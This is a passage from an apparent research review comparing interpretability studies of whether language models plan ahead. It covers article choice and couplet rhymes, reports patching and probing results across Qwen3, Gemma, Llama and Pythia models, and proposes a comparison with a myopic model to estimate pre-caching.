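This is weaker evidence than it seems, because closing the bracket removes the whole sorting rule, including the "1". Any feature that influenced the choice between comma and bracket could have had this effect. Their criteria also require a planning feature to change the next token, so they would miss a purely pre-cached feature.

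Hanna and Ameisen tested instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On the article task, only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, whereas amplifying random features did not help. Freezing all the other features made the effect much weaker, so the planned word must act largely through intermediate steps. This is good evidence of planning, but only one or two words ahead.

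The same models planned little in couplets. Near the end of the second line, they took the rhyme from the first line. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produce a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the changed words leading up to the new rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did, so Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning without clear backward planning.

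Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached the more sweeping conclusion that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters. They took the average difference between the residual streams for two groups of rhymes and added it at either the last word of the first line or the line break. This changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

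However, changing the residual stream at the last word is a poor test of forward planning. It is much like changing the word itself, and a model that doesn't plan ahead would still need that word to produce the rhyme.

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line again. It chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than chance. But a first line about the night may lead to a second line about darkness, which could end in "light" without any plan. Comparing first lines that share a topic but have different rhymes would help separate the effect of planning from that of topic.

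Ma and Rui tested the two positions separately. They replaced the residual stream at one position with the stream from a prompt that had a different rhyme, then counted how often the second line used the new rhyme. The table shows the percentages when they replaced the stream at every layer.

| Model | replaced at the rhyme word | replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
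| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Around layer 30, the position that controlled the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break, and five attention heads moved most of the information between them. Probes could also decode the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but replacing the residual stream there had almost no effect, so successful decoding again did not show that the models used the information.

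The rhyme information at Gemma-3-27B's line break is a good candidate for a pre-cached feature, since it probably helps little in predicting the first word of the next line. It is weaker evidence of planning, because Ma and Rui did not measure whether the words leading up to the rhyme changed to suit the new rhyme. They also used only five pairs of prompts.

### Different questions, and one disagreement

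Most of these findings are compatible. Rofin and colleagues asked which features help a linear map predict later tokens in ordinary text, whereas the planning studies examined what a model uses in texts where preparing for later tokens helps. Direct features can account for most look-ahead on average even if a model stores a rhyme or plans an article in particular cases.

The studies disagree about whether small models plan their rhymes. Maar and colleagues find planning in every model they tested, while Nainani and colleagues find none in Gemma 2 2B's couplet and Hanna and Ameisen find little in Qwen3. Much of the disagreement depends on whether changing the rhyme word's own representation counts as changing a plan.

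Comparing models by size does not show whether stored features explain prediction several tokens ahead. Wu and colleagues found that removing pre-caching hurts performance more in larger Pythia models, which they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters. But Hanna and Ameisen found reliable article planning only at 14 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui found that only a 27-billion-parameter model used rhyme information at the line break. The growing effect in Pythia therefore probably comes more from other kinds of stored information than from planning. Large size is also not sufficient for planning at the line break, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not use rhyme information there.

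A better test of whether pre-caching explains look-ahead would fit the same maps to an ordinary model and a myopic one. Wu and colleagues' two GPT-2 models would suit this test because they had the same training data and nearly the same loss. If the maps predicted later tokens equally well from both models, pre-caching would not be needed for look-ahead of this kind. If their predictions were worse from the myopic model, the difference would estimate how much pre-caching contributes. Scoring prose, code and couplets separately would reveal a contribution limited to one kind of text, which an average could hide.
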